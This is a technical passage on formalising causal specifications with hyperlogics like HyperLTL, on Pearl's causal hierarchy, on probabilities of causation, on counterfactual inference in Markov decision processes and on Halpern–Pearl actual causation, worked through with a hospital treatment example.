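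∀τ ∃τ′. (*t*(τ) ∧ *s*(τ) ∧ ¬*r*(τ) ∧ X G(*r*(τ) ∧ ¬*t*(τ) ∧ ¬*s*(τ))) → (¬*t*(τ′) ∧ G(*s*(τ) ↔ *s*(τ′)) ∧ G¬*r*(τ′))

The part before the arrow holds only for the shared run. Among systems that have this run, the formula holds in exactly those where *t* passes the but-for test on it. By Theorem 6, no trace property can make this kind of distinction.

### Removing runs

This extra power comes from the existential quantifier, which lets a condition require that a run exist. But it also means that refinement, the step-by-step narrowing of a loose specification, can make the condition false.

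Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the danger with a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that the possible outputs should not depend on the secret. If a programmer changes the program to always output the secret, the change only removes runs, but the new program violates the policy.

The but-for formula can also become false when a run is removed. If we remove {*s*} { } … from the drug system, the treated patient who also had *s* no longer has a counterpart. The open system also satisfies the formula, but an engineer can refine it into the recovery system, which doesn't.

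Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a set of runs satisfies the condition, so do all its subsets. A HyperLTL formula with only universal quantifiers is always subset-closed, because removing runs leaves fewer combinations to check. This distinction can matter for compilers too, since they may also settle choices that the source program left open. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) proves that its basic method for showing that compilation preserves a security property is sound when the property has only universal quantifiers, then generalises the method to handle the rest.

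It is tempting, then, to look for a universal version of the but-for formula:

∀τ ∀τ′. (*t*(τ) ∧ F *r*(τ) ∧ ¬*t*(τ′) ∧ G(*s*(τ) ↔ *s*(τ′))) → G¬*r*(τ′)

This requires that if a treated patient recovers, no untreated patient with the same *s* does. It agrees with the but-for formula in the three cure systems but fails in the open system, as does the stricter definition of cause discussed earlier.

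Its weakness is that it never requires an untreated patient to exist. Every subset-closed condition has a similar weakness. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) points out that, for an important class of these conditions, if any system satisfies the condition, then so does some system with a single run, which has no other run to be compared with.

### An agent that always treats

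So far *t* has been an input that anyone might set either way. Now suppose that a software agent decides, and that its policy is to treat every patient. If the drug works, the runs of the agent and its environment together are

- {*t*, *s*} {*r*} {*r*} …
- {*t*} {*r*} {*r*} …

The but-for formula is false of this set because both patients got well and neither has an untreated counterpart. An agent that cured everybody therefore violates it. If every run contains *t*, the formula can be true only if no patient gets well, so requiring both "treat everyone" and the but-for formula rules out any recovery.

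The universal version is true of this set. It is also true in the recovery environment, where the drug does nothing, because an agent that always treats produces the same two runs there.

No subset-closed condition avoids this problem. If such a condition accepts the drug system with all four of its runs, it also accepts the two treated runs by themselves, and so it accepts the always-treating agent in the recovery environment. A condition preserved under refinement therefore accepts the useless drug, while the but-for formula rejects both the useless drug and the useful one.

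An agent in the drug environment can satisfy the but-for formula by sometimes withholding the drug, however rarely, both from patients with *s* and from patients without it. This resembles a trial with a very small control group. But if the drug works, the untreated patients stay ill, which the hospital presumably didn't intend.

A better remedy is to keep the agent's policy out of the comparison. We check the formula against the environment, treating *t* as an input that can take either value, and then ask which of the environment's runs the agent produces. Coenen and colleagues require their systems to accept every input, so the untreated run always exists. They can require this because they have a model of the system, including parts that no actual agent would visit.

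The logic in *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) can express this requirement. HyperLTL's quantifiers range only over a system's runs. This logic adds quantifiers over all conceivable sequences, so a formula can require the system to have a run with each conceivable sequence of inputs. The always-treating agent and its environment together fail this requirement because they have no run in which *t* is absent.

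In the but-for formula, the counterpart τ′ has to be a run that the environment would really produce. If τ′ could be any conceivable run, the formula would be true in the drug, recovery and side-channel systems alike. There is always a conceivable run in which the patient has no treatment and stays ill, even if the illness in fact passes by itself.

Without a model of the environment, that run has to come from experiments, which have their own limits. Tschantz and colleagues consider an analyst who can send inputs to a running system and watch its outputs, but can't look inside it or reset it. They prove that if this analyst's method ever reports interference, it will sometimes report it where there is none, because another system would have produced the same outputs regardless of the inputs. They propose instead to assign treatments at random across many similar units, which gives only statistical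 evidence.

### The cost of checking

Given a finite model of the system, a program can check any HyperLTL formula. For the but-for formula, one method that Finkbeiner describes works as follows:

1. Turn the part after the quantifiers into an automaton that reads two runs side by side.
2. Restrict the second run to runs of the system, and then hide it. The result is an automaton that accepts a run τ exactly when a suitable τ′ exists.
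3. Check that this automaton accepts every run of the system.

The third step is the expensive one. The automaton from step 2 works by guessing τ′ as it goes along, and to show that it rejects some run, one has to show that every possible guess fails. Turning such an automaton into one for the runs it rejects can make it exponentially larger. A formula whose quantifiers are all of one kind avoids this step. Each further switch between ∀ and ∃ brings it back:

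| Quantifiers | Example | Memory needed as the system grows |
|---|---|---|
| One kind | universal version; Coenen's version | logarithmic |
| One switch | noninference; but-for formula | polynomial |
| Two switches | ∀∃∀ | exponential |
| Each further switch | | one more exponential |

These figures, which Finkbeiner collects from several sources, are for a fixed formula and a worst-case system. The complexity is much lower for systems without loops, and lower still for those that only branch, like the cure systems, where logarithmic memory is enough for any fixed formula.

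Clarkson and colleagues reported in 2014 that the first tool, their prototype, took up to about ten seconds on systems of at most ten states and couldn't handle medium-sized ones of up to a thousand. Later tools avoid some of the automata constructions. One approach turns a ∀∃ formula into a game in which one player builds τ step by step and the other answers with τ′. For the but-for formula in the drug system, the second player wins by copying *s* and withholding *t*. The method can fail to verify true formulas, because the second player has to move without knowing how τ will continue.

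Building a system that satisfies a HyperLTL formula is harder than checking whether a given system satisfies it. No algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether such a system exists, even if the formulas are restricted to the form ∀∃. If the designer fixes a maximum size for the system, the problem becomes decidable because there are only finitely many candidates to check.

### Stronger logics

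HyperLTL is the weakest in a family of logics for hyperproperties, called hyperlogics. The next strongest, FO[<,E], can express a common deadline, such as "there is a day on which every patient is well". HyperLTL can't, because its formulas quantify over runs first, so the day may vary from run to run.

HyperQPTL is stronger still. It can also introduce auxiliary markers, such as one that is true at every second step, and so compare runs at even-numbered steps only. *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (2020) proves that HyperQPTL is strictly stronger than FO[<,E] by comparing what each can express about a single run. There, FO[<,E] can express only the properties LTL can, while HyperQPTL can express every ω-regular property. Coenen and colleagues use HyperQPTL to encode their full definition of cause.

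An algorithm can check HyperQPTL, and the problem falls in the same broad complexity class as checking HyperLTL. No general algorithm exists for logics much more expressive than HyperQPTL. *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2026) tabulates the known results. For Hyper²LTL, which quantifies over sets of runs, checking is as hard as deciding whether any given statement of third-order arithmetic is true. Third-order arithmetic covers numbers, sets of numbers and sets of such sets.

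Checking also becomes harder when runs can proceed at different speeds. HyperLTL compares each step of one run with the same-numbered step of the other. If skipping the treatment brings the patient's next appointment forward by a day, the same later inputs occur at different steps in the two runs, and the but-for formula treats them as different. Asynchronous HyperLTL can realign the runs, but Regaud and Zimmermann prove that checking it is as hard as deciding which statements of second-order arithmetic are true.

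HyperCTL\*, another extension, allows quantifiers inside temporal operators and remains checkable. Such a quantifier introduces a run that branches off from the current state of an earlier one. This matters if the clinic doesn't record which cases are mild. A HyperLTL formula can then match a treated mild case with an untreated severe one, since their recorded inputs are the same, and make the drug wrongly appear effective. If the model fixes the severity before the treatment decision, a HyperCTL\* formula can require τ′ to branch off at that decision, so that both runs have the same severity. If the agent always treats, however, there is still no untreated branch to compare.

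## Systems with the same runs and different causes

An agent that always treats removes the untreated runs and so hides whether the treatment works. Packaging can hide things too. Suppose the pharmacy supplies the treatment only in a kit with the second compound, so that giving *t* always brings *s* with it, and nobody gives *s* alone. With *a* again standing for whatever makes the doctor decide to treat, two systems fit this description:

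- Linked drug system: *t* = *a*, *s* = *t*, *r* = *t*. The treatment cures, and the second compound does nothing.
- Linked side-channel system: *t* = *a*, *s* = *t*, *r* = *s*. The second compound cures, and the treatment matters only because it comes in the same kit.

Both systems have the same two runs:

- {*t*, *s*} {*r*} {*r*} …
- { } { } { } …

A hyperproperty is a condition on a system's set of runs, so every hyperproperty holds of both systems or of neither. No logic for expressing hyperproperties can distinguish the two systems, not even Hyper²LTL. Adding probabilities doesn't distinguish them either. If the doctor treats seven patients in ten, the first run has probability 0.7 in both systems.

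Even the but-for test on *t* gives the same answer twice, because withholding the kit withholds both compounds. To separate the systems we have to leave *t* alone and block *s*, which means replacing the equation *s* = *t* with *s* = 0:

| System | *r* for a treated patient | *r* had the doctor withheld *t* | *r* had somebody taken *s* out of the kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked drug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
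| Linked side-channel | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column describes a patient with *t* and without *s*, and neither system has a run like that. The equations still give an answer, because the equation for *r* covers combinations of *t* and *s* that never occur in practice. For the hospital, this column decides whether the cure came "through a side channel". (Effects that travel along chosen routes have a theory of their own.)

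A designer can make the difference expressible in ordinary specifications by adding a switch. Let *k* be an input that removes the second compound from the kit, so that *s* = *t* ∧ ¬*k*. The linked drug system then has the run {*t*, *k*} {*r*} … and the linked side-channel system has {*t*, *k*} { } …, so LTL is enough to separate them, with the formula (*t* ∧ *k*) → X *r*. But somebody has to build the switch and try it, or already know the equation for *r*.

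A third system, in which *t* = *a*, *s* = *a* and *r* = *a*, has the same two runs. The doctor might be able to recognize patients who are about to recover, and give the kit only to them. Neither compound has any effect here, and every treated patient would have recovered without the kit. Yet the HyperLTL but-for formula, without its clause about *s*, is true in all three systems, because each has an untreated patient who stayed ill.

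Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) show in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for any model whose variables depend on one another, there is another model that produces exactly the same observations, but in which a single background factor drives every variable and no variable affects any other.

### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, the "seeing, doing and imagining" met earlier. For the cure they look like this:

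- Observation: P(*r* | *t*), the share of patients who recover among those who happened to get the treatment.
- Intervention: P(*r* | do(*t*)), the share who would recover if we gave everybody the treatment.
- Counterfactual: the probability that a patient who had the treatment and recovered would have stayed ill without it.

We can answer all three with a structural causal model once its background factors have probabilities. For an observation, we add up the probabilities of all the background settings that produce the event. For an intervention, we first replace an equation, then add up the probabilities the same way. For a counterfactual, we solve two or more versions of the equations at each background setting and count only the settings where every version gives the required result. As with the unrecorded mild cases, HyperLTL formulas can't require runs to share a background setting,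 because they match runs only on what the runs record.

Bareinboim and colleagues use a hypothetical drug to show how much the levels can differ. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Treated patients survive exactly when they are resistant. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant people have.

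If everyone had to take the drug, only 25% of patients would survive, compared with 40% if no one took it. Yet 74% of the patients who took it survive, against 32% of those who didn't. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who lived would have died with it. The doctors' actual prescriptions give a survival rate of about 44%, better than treating everyone or no one.

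### A coin that no trial can read

Blocking *s* is an intervention, and a trial could carry it out by giving some patients a kit without the second compound. But experiments can also fail to distinguish systems with different causes, as with the two populations that gave identical trial results. To represent those populations as a pair of models, let *U* be a hidden fair coin, flipped independently for each patient.

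- Unaffected model: *r* = *U*. The treatment does nothing.
- Flip model: *r* = *U* if the patient has no treatment, and *r* = 1 − *U* if the patient has it.

| Coin | Unaffected: treated | Unaffected: untreated | Flip: treated | Flip: untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U* = 0 | ill | ill | well | ill |
| *U* = 1 | well | well | ill | well |

As before, 50% of patients recover in each arm of a randomised trial, whichever model is true. In the unaffected model, every treated patient who recovered had a coin that landed on 1 and would have recovered anyway. In the flip model, every such patient had a coin that landed on 0 and would have stayed ill without the treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues give an equivalent example of a patient who took a treatment and died. Their two models give the same results for every observation and experiment, but in one the patient would have died regardless,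 and in the other the treatment caused the death.

Both models have the same four runs. The runs also have the same probabilities in both models however the doctor chooses *t*, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the coin. Hyperproperties therefore can't distinguish the models, and neither can extensions such as HyperPCTL that compare probabilities. The but-for formula is true in both models, since for each treated patient who got well there is an untreated one who stayed ill. In the unaffected model, though, that untreated patient's coin landed the other way.

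The example depends on the coin staying hidden. If *U* is a gene and a laboratory learns to test for it, the hospital can split its trial by variant. Under the flip model, it will then find that the treatment cures everybody with one variant and harms everybody with the other.

### How often the levels collapse

A higher level collapses to a lower one when the lower level determines everything at the higher, meaning that every model that agrees with the true model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observations never determine all the facts about interventions, and that the facts about interventions almost never determine all the counterfactuals.

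For a fixed, finite set of observable variables, two models count as the same if they agree on all counterfactuals, so each model is a point in a space of probabilities. "Almost never" means that the points where any collapse occurs have total volume zero in this space, so the probability of picking one at random, from any smooth distribution, is zero. To prove this for the upper two levels, Bareinboim and colleagues take two background settings that lead to different outcomes under some intervention and exchange those outcomes with a small probability. If done carefully, this leaves all the experimental results unchanged but changes the joint distribution of outcomes under different interventions.

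The drug system is one of the exceptions. When *r* = *t*, a trial finds everybody well in one arm and nobody in the other, so every model that fits the trial has the same counterfactuals. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) likewise gives fully deterministic models as a simple case of collapse. This class has volume zero, but engineers don't pick systems at random, and a chip whose outputs follow from its recorded inputs belongs to it. Enough experiments on such a chip can settle a counterfactual. The theorem matters more for patients, and for any environment in which the same action can have different outcomes for unrecorded reasons.

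The two coin models may not really differ if the coin stands for irreducible chance, since no experiment could ever separate them and it is unclear what would make it true that this coin would have landed the same way in the other arm. The case for treating them as the same is much weaker if *U* is a gene that nobody has found yet. The hospital will usually not know which situation it is in. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers doubt whether counterfactual claims mean anything, but courts still have to judge such claims. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) points out that a malpractice claim has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in care.

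### Bounds on necessity

Data can narrow down a counterfactual without determining it. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) define the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. In the hospital example, PN is the probability that a treated and cured patient passes the but-for test.

Suppose a randomised trial finds that a share *q*₁ of treated patients recover and a share *q*₀ of untreated ones. Then

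max(0, *q*₁ − *q*₀) / *q*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*q*₁, 1 − *q*₀) / *q*₁

For the lower bound, at most a share *q*₀ of the treated group would have recovered anyway, so at least *q*₁ − *q*₀ of the group recovered only because of the treatment. Dividing by *q*₁ gives their share of those who recovered. For the upper bound, the patients who recovered only because of the treatment can't outnumber those who recovered with it, or those who would have stayed ill without it.

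With *q*₁ = *q*₀ = 0.5, as in the coin example, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the trial does not narrow the range of PN. If 90% recover with the treatment and 5% without it, PN is at least 0.94 in every model that fits the data. The hospital's goal is therefore hardest to verify for illnesses that often clear up without treatment.

Combining a trial with records of what people chose for themselves can do better than either source alone. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who took a drug of his own accord. The death rates per thousand are:

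| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| People who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer points to the trial, where the drug barely changes the death rate. If one simply took the excess deaths as a share of all deaths in the drug arm, the probability that the drug killed Mr. A would be (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%. The right answer is 100%, and one can get it by counting. Picture 2,000 people, half of whom choose the drug. According to the trial, if nobody took it, 14 per thousand would die, which makes 28 deaths. But the 1,000 people who refused the drug already account for 28 deaths, so without the drug nobody in the other group would have died. The two who did die, Mr. A among them, died because of it. As a formula, the lower bound is

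PN ≥ [P(death) − P(death | do(no drug))] / P(drug and death) = (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

Tian and Pearl chose these numbers to make the point, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. If the trial death rate among people without the drug were 15 per thousand instead of 14, the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0.

They also comment on a rule, used by courts, that a manufacturer is responsible if exposure more than doubles the risk. In a population without confounding, where no hidden factor influences both exposure and outcome, doubling the risk guarantees that PN is at least one half. But PN can be at least one half even when the risk does not double. In the lawsuit, the drug was certainly to blame, although the risk in the trial was only 1.14 times as high.

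Getting a single value for PN from a trial requires a further assumption, usually monotonicity: the treatment never makes anybody ill who would otherwise have been well. PN then equals its lower bound, (*q*₁ − *q*₀)/*q*₁. In the coin example this is 0, because monotonicity excludes the flip model, in which half the patients are worse off with the treatment. Trial results and observational records together can sometimes refute monotonicity, but they can't confirm it. Monotonicity is a property of the structural equations, and *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, remarks that computing counterfactuals requires either those equations or at least some of their properties.

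*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for causes and effects with more than two values, such as several doses and several degrees of recovery. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the Tian–Pearl bounds, which assume nothing about causal structure, by using whatever part of that structure is known.

### Markov decision processes

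Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and the transition function introduced earlier. The transition function can be written as a table of probabilities. This table contains only facts at the level of intervention, so, like a trial, it does not determine counterfactuals. The coin example is an MDP with a single decision.

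An MDP can be written as a causal model in which the next state is a function *f* of the current state, the action and a chance factor *U*. The transition table fixes how often *f* yields each next state for each action, but it doesn't fix which next states different actions would yield at the same value of *U*.

Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states:

| Next state | Probability under the actual action | Probability under the alternative | Ratio |
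|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

We can draw from such a distribution by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per state, each as long as the state's probability, and choosing the state whose segment contains a random point *U*. Suppose the agent took the actual action and landed in state 2. With the segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, *U* must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, state 2 occupies the segment from 0 to 0.25 and state 3 the segment from 0.25 to 0.5, so the same point would have put the agent in state 3. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same calculation gives state 4. Both orders reproduce the whole table of probabilities, so no data could favour one of them.

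State 3 is an odd answer because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. If the outcome was *i*, it could have been *j* under another action only if that action multiplies the probability of *j* by a larger factor than the probability of *i*. In the example, only state 4 has a larger factor than state 2, so the agent would have landed in state 4 or in state 2 again.

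Stability alone doesn't always give definite probabilities, so they choose a specific mechanism that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model:

next state = the *j* with the largest value of log *p*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability of state *j* from the table. Each *g*ⱼ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log *u*) with *u* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This rule selects each state *j* with probability *p*ⱼ. To compute a counterfactual, one draws sets of noise values, keeps those that reproduce the observed next state, substitutes the other action's probabilities, and finds the new maximum.

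The method assumes that nature works this way, with one noise value for each possible next state that stays the same whichever action the agent takes. Since the rule can reproduce any table of probabilities, no data could count against this assumption. When there are only two actions and two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model selects the unaffected model in the coin example. Both arms have the same probabilities and the same noise, so they have the same outcome. The trial gives no reason to prefer the unaffected model, though it may be a sensible default.

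Oberst and Sontag propose the method for finding cases that doctors should review, a purpose it can serve even when its answers are wrong. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and learned a treatment policy from records that left out blood sugar and diabetes. Standard evaluation rated the new policy above the simulated doctors' policy, although it was worse, and the counterfactual method overestimated it just as much on average. But the method also picked out the 10% of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. One such patient's chart showed the policy stopping treatment while blood sugar was dangerously low. Examining this single counterfactual revealed the mistake, which came from the learned transition table.

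### Bounds in place of a chosen model

More recently, researchers have dropped the chosen mechanism and looked for conclusions that hold in every compatible causal model. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, treat each value of the chance factor as a complete list of where every action in every state would lead. The number of such lists grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, so searching over all their probabilities becomes impractical. Lally and colleagues prove that for MDPs the search reduces to short formulas. With two actions, two outcomes and no added assumptions, these formulas give the same bounds on necessity as Tian and Pearl's for a randomised trial.

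In a three-state example, the agent moves from state 0 to state 1, although it could have landed in any of the three. The counterfactual question is where it would have landed if it had started from state 1, which leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Without assumptions, the counterfactual probability of state 2 can be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable, because the agent could have landed in state 2 and didn't, which shouldn't make state 2 more likely than its usual 0.6. They therefore assume that an outcome that was possible but didn't happen never becomes more likely in the counterfactual. This assumption caps state 0 at 0.4 and state 2 at 0.6, and since the two must add up to 1, the probability of state 2 is exactly 0.6.

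In larger environments the assumptions narrow the bounds less. For a grid-navigation task in which moves are fairly reliable, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds is 0.10 without the assumptions and 0.08 with them. When moves are unreliable, the gap is 0.65 without them and 0.55 with them. This fits the earlier point about deterministic systems, that experiments reveal more about counterfactuals when the environment involves less chance.

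Lally and colleagues also use the bounds to choose actions that would have done well under the least favourable compatible model. Their policies scored higher in this worst case than Gumbel-max policies in all five test environments. The method optimises the worst-case score, so its policies were certain to do at least as well, but some of the margins are large. In the sepsis simulator, the average worst-case score was 1,660, against −85 for Gumbel-max.

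In practice somebody also has to estimate the transition probabilities. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, replace each probability with a confidence interval and derive bounds that cover both the statistical error and the choice of causal model. One of their tests estimates how well a better policy would have done on paths recorded under a worse one:

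| Recorded paths used for the estimates | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data can narrow the interval only to the one in the last row, 249 to 387. That remaining range comes from uncertainty about the causal model, which no number of further paths would remove.

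The later paper also looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a better result under every compatible model. On one path that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most cases, and changing two would have taken the agent to its goal more than 60% of the time. Lally and colleagues compare these sets to actual causes, except that identifying an actual cause requires the true equations and background factors. Gumbel-max often underestimates how many changes were needed, which is risky if somebody acts on the explanation.

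### Branching time

Temporal logic can express what might have happened by using branching time. Linear logics such as LTL treat a system's behaviour as separate runs, whereas a branching-time logic such as CTL or CTL\* treats it as a tree in which each state has one or more possible next states. A formula can then express that some branch from the current state leads to recovery, or that all of them do.

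The branching-time tree holds more information than the set of runs because it also records which choices are still open at each state. For example, patients at two clinics arrive, go through triage and then either get the treatment or don't. In one clinic, the doctor decides after triage. In the other, the receptionist decides on arrival by sending the patient to one of two wards, and triage changes nothing. Both clinics have the same runs, so no hyperproperty of those runs separates them. But the formula "after triage, treatment and no treatment are both still possible" is true only in the clinic where the doctor decides.

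That isn't enough for the linked pair. Each system has one branch with *t*, *s* and then *r*, and another with none of them, so their trees are identical and every branching-time formula has the same truth value in both. Every branch follows the system's existing rules, but an intervention changes one of them and can lead to a state that no branch contains, such as a patient with *t* and without *s*. In the system where the doctor treats only patients who are about to recover, the untreated branch also involves a different kind of patient, one who was going to stay ill.

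In an MDP, every action is available at a decision, so following the branch for another action is an intervention on that action. But chance outcomes are drawn again on the new branch, so following it doesn't give a counterfactual. The two coin models have the same tree with the same probabilities, and nothing in the tree connects the coin's result on the treated branch with its result on the untreated one.

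In *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi and Paoletti (2022) similarly object that existing temporal logics evaluate a formula under one fixed configuration of the system, and so can't express how likely failure would have been under a different policy. Their logic, PCFTL, adds an operator for interventions, including interventions in the past. It evaluates formulas on a Gumbel-max model of the MDP, so its result for the treated patient whose coin nobody saw would be that the treatment made no difference.

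## Actual causation when causes compete

Someone who knows the equations can compute every counterfactual about a patient, but still has to decide which counterfactual "because" refers to. The but-for test uses the simplest one, which is whether the patient would have stayed ill without the treatment. This test works in the drug, recovery and side-channel systems, but it fails when a second cause would have cured the patient anyway.

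Two more versions of the example show this. In the either-way system, each compound is enough by itself:

*t* = *a*, *s* = *b*, *r* = *t* ∨ *s*

In the backup system, the second compound acts only on an illness that the treatment hasn't already cleared. To write this down we need two more variables, *h*ₜ for "the treatment clears the illness" and *h*ₛ for "the second compound clears the illness":

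*t* = *a*, *s* = *b*, *h*ₜ = *t*, *h*ₛ = *s* ∧ ¬*h*ₜ, *r* = *h*ₜ ∨ *h*ₛ

Suppose again that the patient gets both compounds and recovers. In both systems, the second compound *s* would have cured the patient without the treatment *t*, and *t* would have done so without *s*. So neither compound is a but-for cause, and the but-for test can't distinguish these patients from one whose illness passed by itself. This is clearly wrong for the backup system, where the treatment cleared the illness and the second compound did nothing. Halpern discusses a standard example from philosophy with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have if hers hadn't got there first.

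Substituting for *h*ₜ and *h*ₛ in the last equation gives *r* = *t* ∨ (*s* ∧ ¬*t*), which is equivalent to *t* ∨ *s*. The two systems respond identically to every combination of *t* and *s*, so no trial that varies only the two compounds can distinguish them. They differ in the steps between the compounds and the recovery.

### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl's idea is to apply the but-for test while holding some other variables fixed. They call such a setting of the other variables a contingency. They published one definition in 2001 and a revised one in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. The 2015 version is the simplest. Let *X* be one or more variables, *x* their actual values, and φ the effect, such as *r* = 1. Then *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ, given a model and its background factors, if three conditions hold:

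- AC1. *X* = *x* and φ are both actually true.
- AC2. There is a set *W* of other variables, and an alternative setting *x*′ of *X*, such that φ is false when we set *X* to *x*′ and hold every variable in *W* at its actual value.
- AC3. *X* is minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2.

When *W* is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if giving the drug caused the cure, then giving the drug and sneezing would also count as a cause.

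In the backup system, we can take *X* to be *t* and *W* to be *h*ₛ, whose actual value is 0. If we set *t* = 0 and hold *h*ₛ at 0, then *h*ₜ = 0 and *r* = 0, so the treatment is a cause. The second compound is not a cause, because removing *s* leaves *h*ₜ at 1, and holding other variables at their actual values can't change that. *s* is not part of a larger cause either. Any set of earlier variables that makes *r* = 0 has to include *t* or *h*ₜ, and each of those is a cause by itself, so AC3 excludes the larger set.

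In the either-way system, holding variables fixed does not make *t* = 1 or *s* = 1 a cause by itself. If we set *t* = 0, *s* is still 1, whether or not we hold it there, and the patient recovers. The same is true if we set *s* = 0 instead, since *t* is still 1. Setting both to 0 makes *r* false, so the cause is the pair "*t* = 1 and *s* = 1". Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause".

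The 2005 definition differs only in AC2, where the contingency may use values that the variables did not actually have. One divides the model's variables into a set *Z*, which contains *X* and roughly forms the route from cause to effect, and a set *W* of everything else. AC2 then has two halves:

- (a) For some *x*′ and some setting *w* of *W*, φ is false when *X* = *x*′ and *W* = *w*.
- (b) With *X* back at its actual value *x*, φ stays true when we set any subset of *W* to its values in *w* and hold any subset of *Z* at its actual values.

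This makes *t* a cause by itself in the either-way system. If *s* is in *W* and set to 0, the patient is ill without *t* and well with it, which satisfies (a). The patient is also well with *t* when *s* returns to 1, which satisfies (b). By symmetry, *s* is a cause too.

Half (b) rules out the same approach for *s* in the backup system. Putting *t* in *W* and setting it to 0 makes recovery depend on *s*, but (b) then requires the patient to recover with *s* = 1 and *t* = 0 even if we hold *h*ₛ at its actual value of 0. In that case both routes are inactive, so the patient stays ill.

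| System | But-for causes of *r* | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | *t* | *t* | *t* |
| Recovery | none | none | none |
| Side-channel | *s* | *s* | *s* |
| Either-way | none | *t*, and also *s* | *t* and *s* jointly |
| Backup | none | *t* | *t* |

Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones. The 2015 definition also takes less computation to apply. Checking whether the value of one variable is a cause is NP-complete, roughly as hard as finding values that make a Boolean formula true. Under the 2001 definition, the problem is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. Causes always consist of a single variable under the 2001 definition, but they can include more than one under the 2005 definition. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) showed this,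 correcting Halpern and Pearl's earlier claim that causes under the 2005 definition are always single variables.

The 2005 and 2015 definitions can give different answers when the amount of each cause matters. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 are enough, the case has the same structure as the either-way system. If it takes 80, A is a cause under both definitions, but B isn't a cause under the 2015 definition, since A's waste was enough whatever B did. Under the 2005 definition, B's status depends on what A could have dumped. If A's only options were 0 and 100 kilograms, B isn't a cause. If A could also have dumped 50, B is a cause, because its 60 kilograms would then have made the difference. It is strange that an option A didn't take should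 affect whether B is a cause. However, Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributing cause. He would handle this with a separate measure of degrees of blame.

### What the hospital should ask for

A goal that requires only "because of *t*" is ambiguous for patients in the either-way system, because the treatment is a cause under the 2005 definition but only part of one under the 2015 definition. The hospital should accept parts of causes if it only wants the treatment to have contributed to the outcome, but not if it wants the treatment to have caused the outcome alone.

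The original wording, "because of the treatment, not through a side channel", is easier and can be read as "*t* is a cause of *r* or part of one, and *s* is neither". Under both definitions, the drug and backup systems meet this goal and the other three don't. The either-way system fails because the second compound has the same status as the treatment.

A harder problem is that the verdict depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started, so the either-way equation applies. In the cure example, suppose we add a variable *n* = *s* ∧ ¬*t*, meaning that only the second compound was given, and write *r* = *t* ∨ *n*. The outcome is the same as before for every combination of *t* and *s*. But *n* is actually 0, and if we hold it there and remove *t*, the patient stays ill. Now *t* is the only cause,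 and *s* isn't part of any cause. If we instead add *m* = *t* ∧ ¬*s* and write *r* = *s* ∨ *m*, *s* becomes the only cause.

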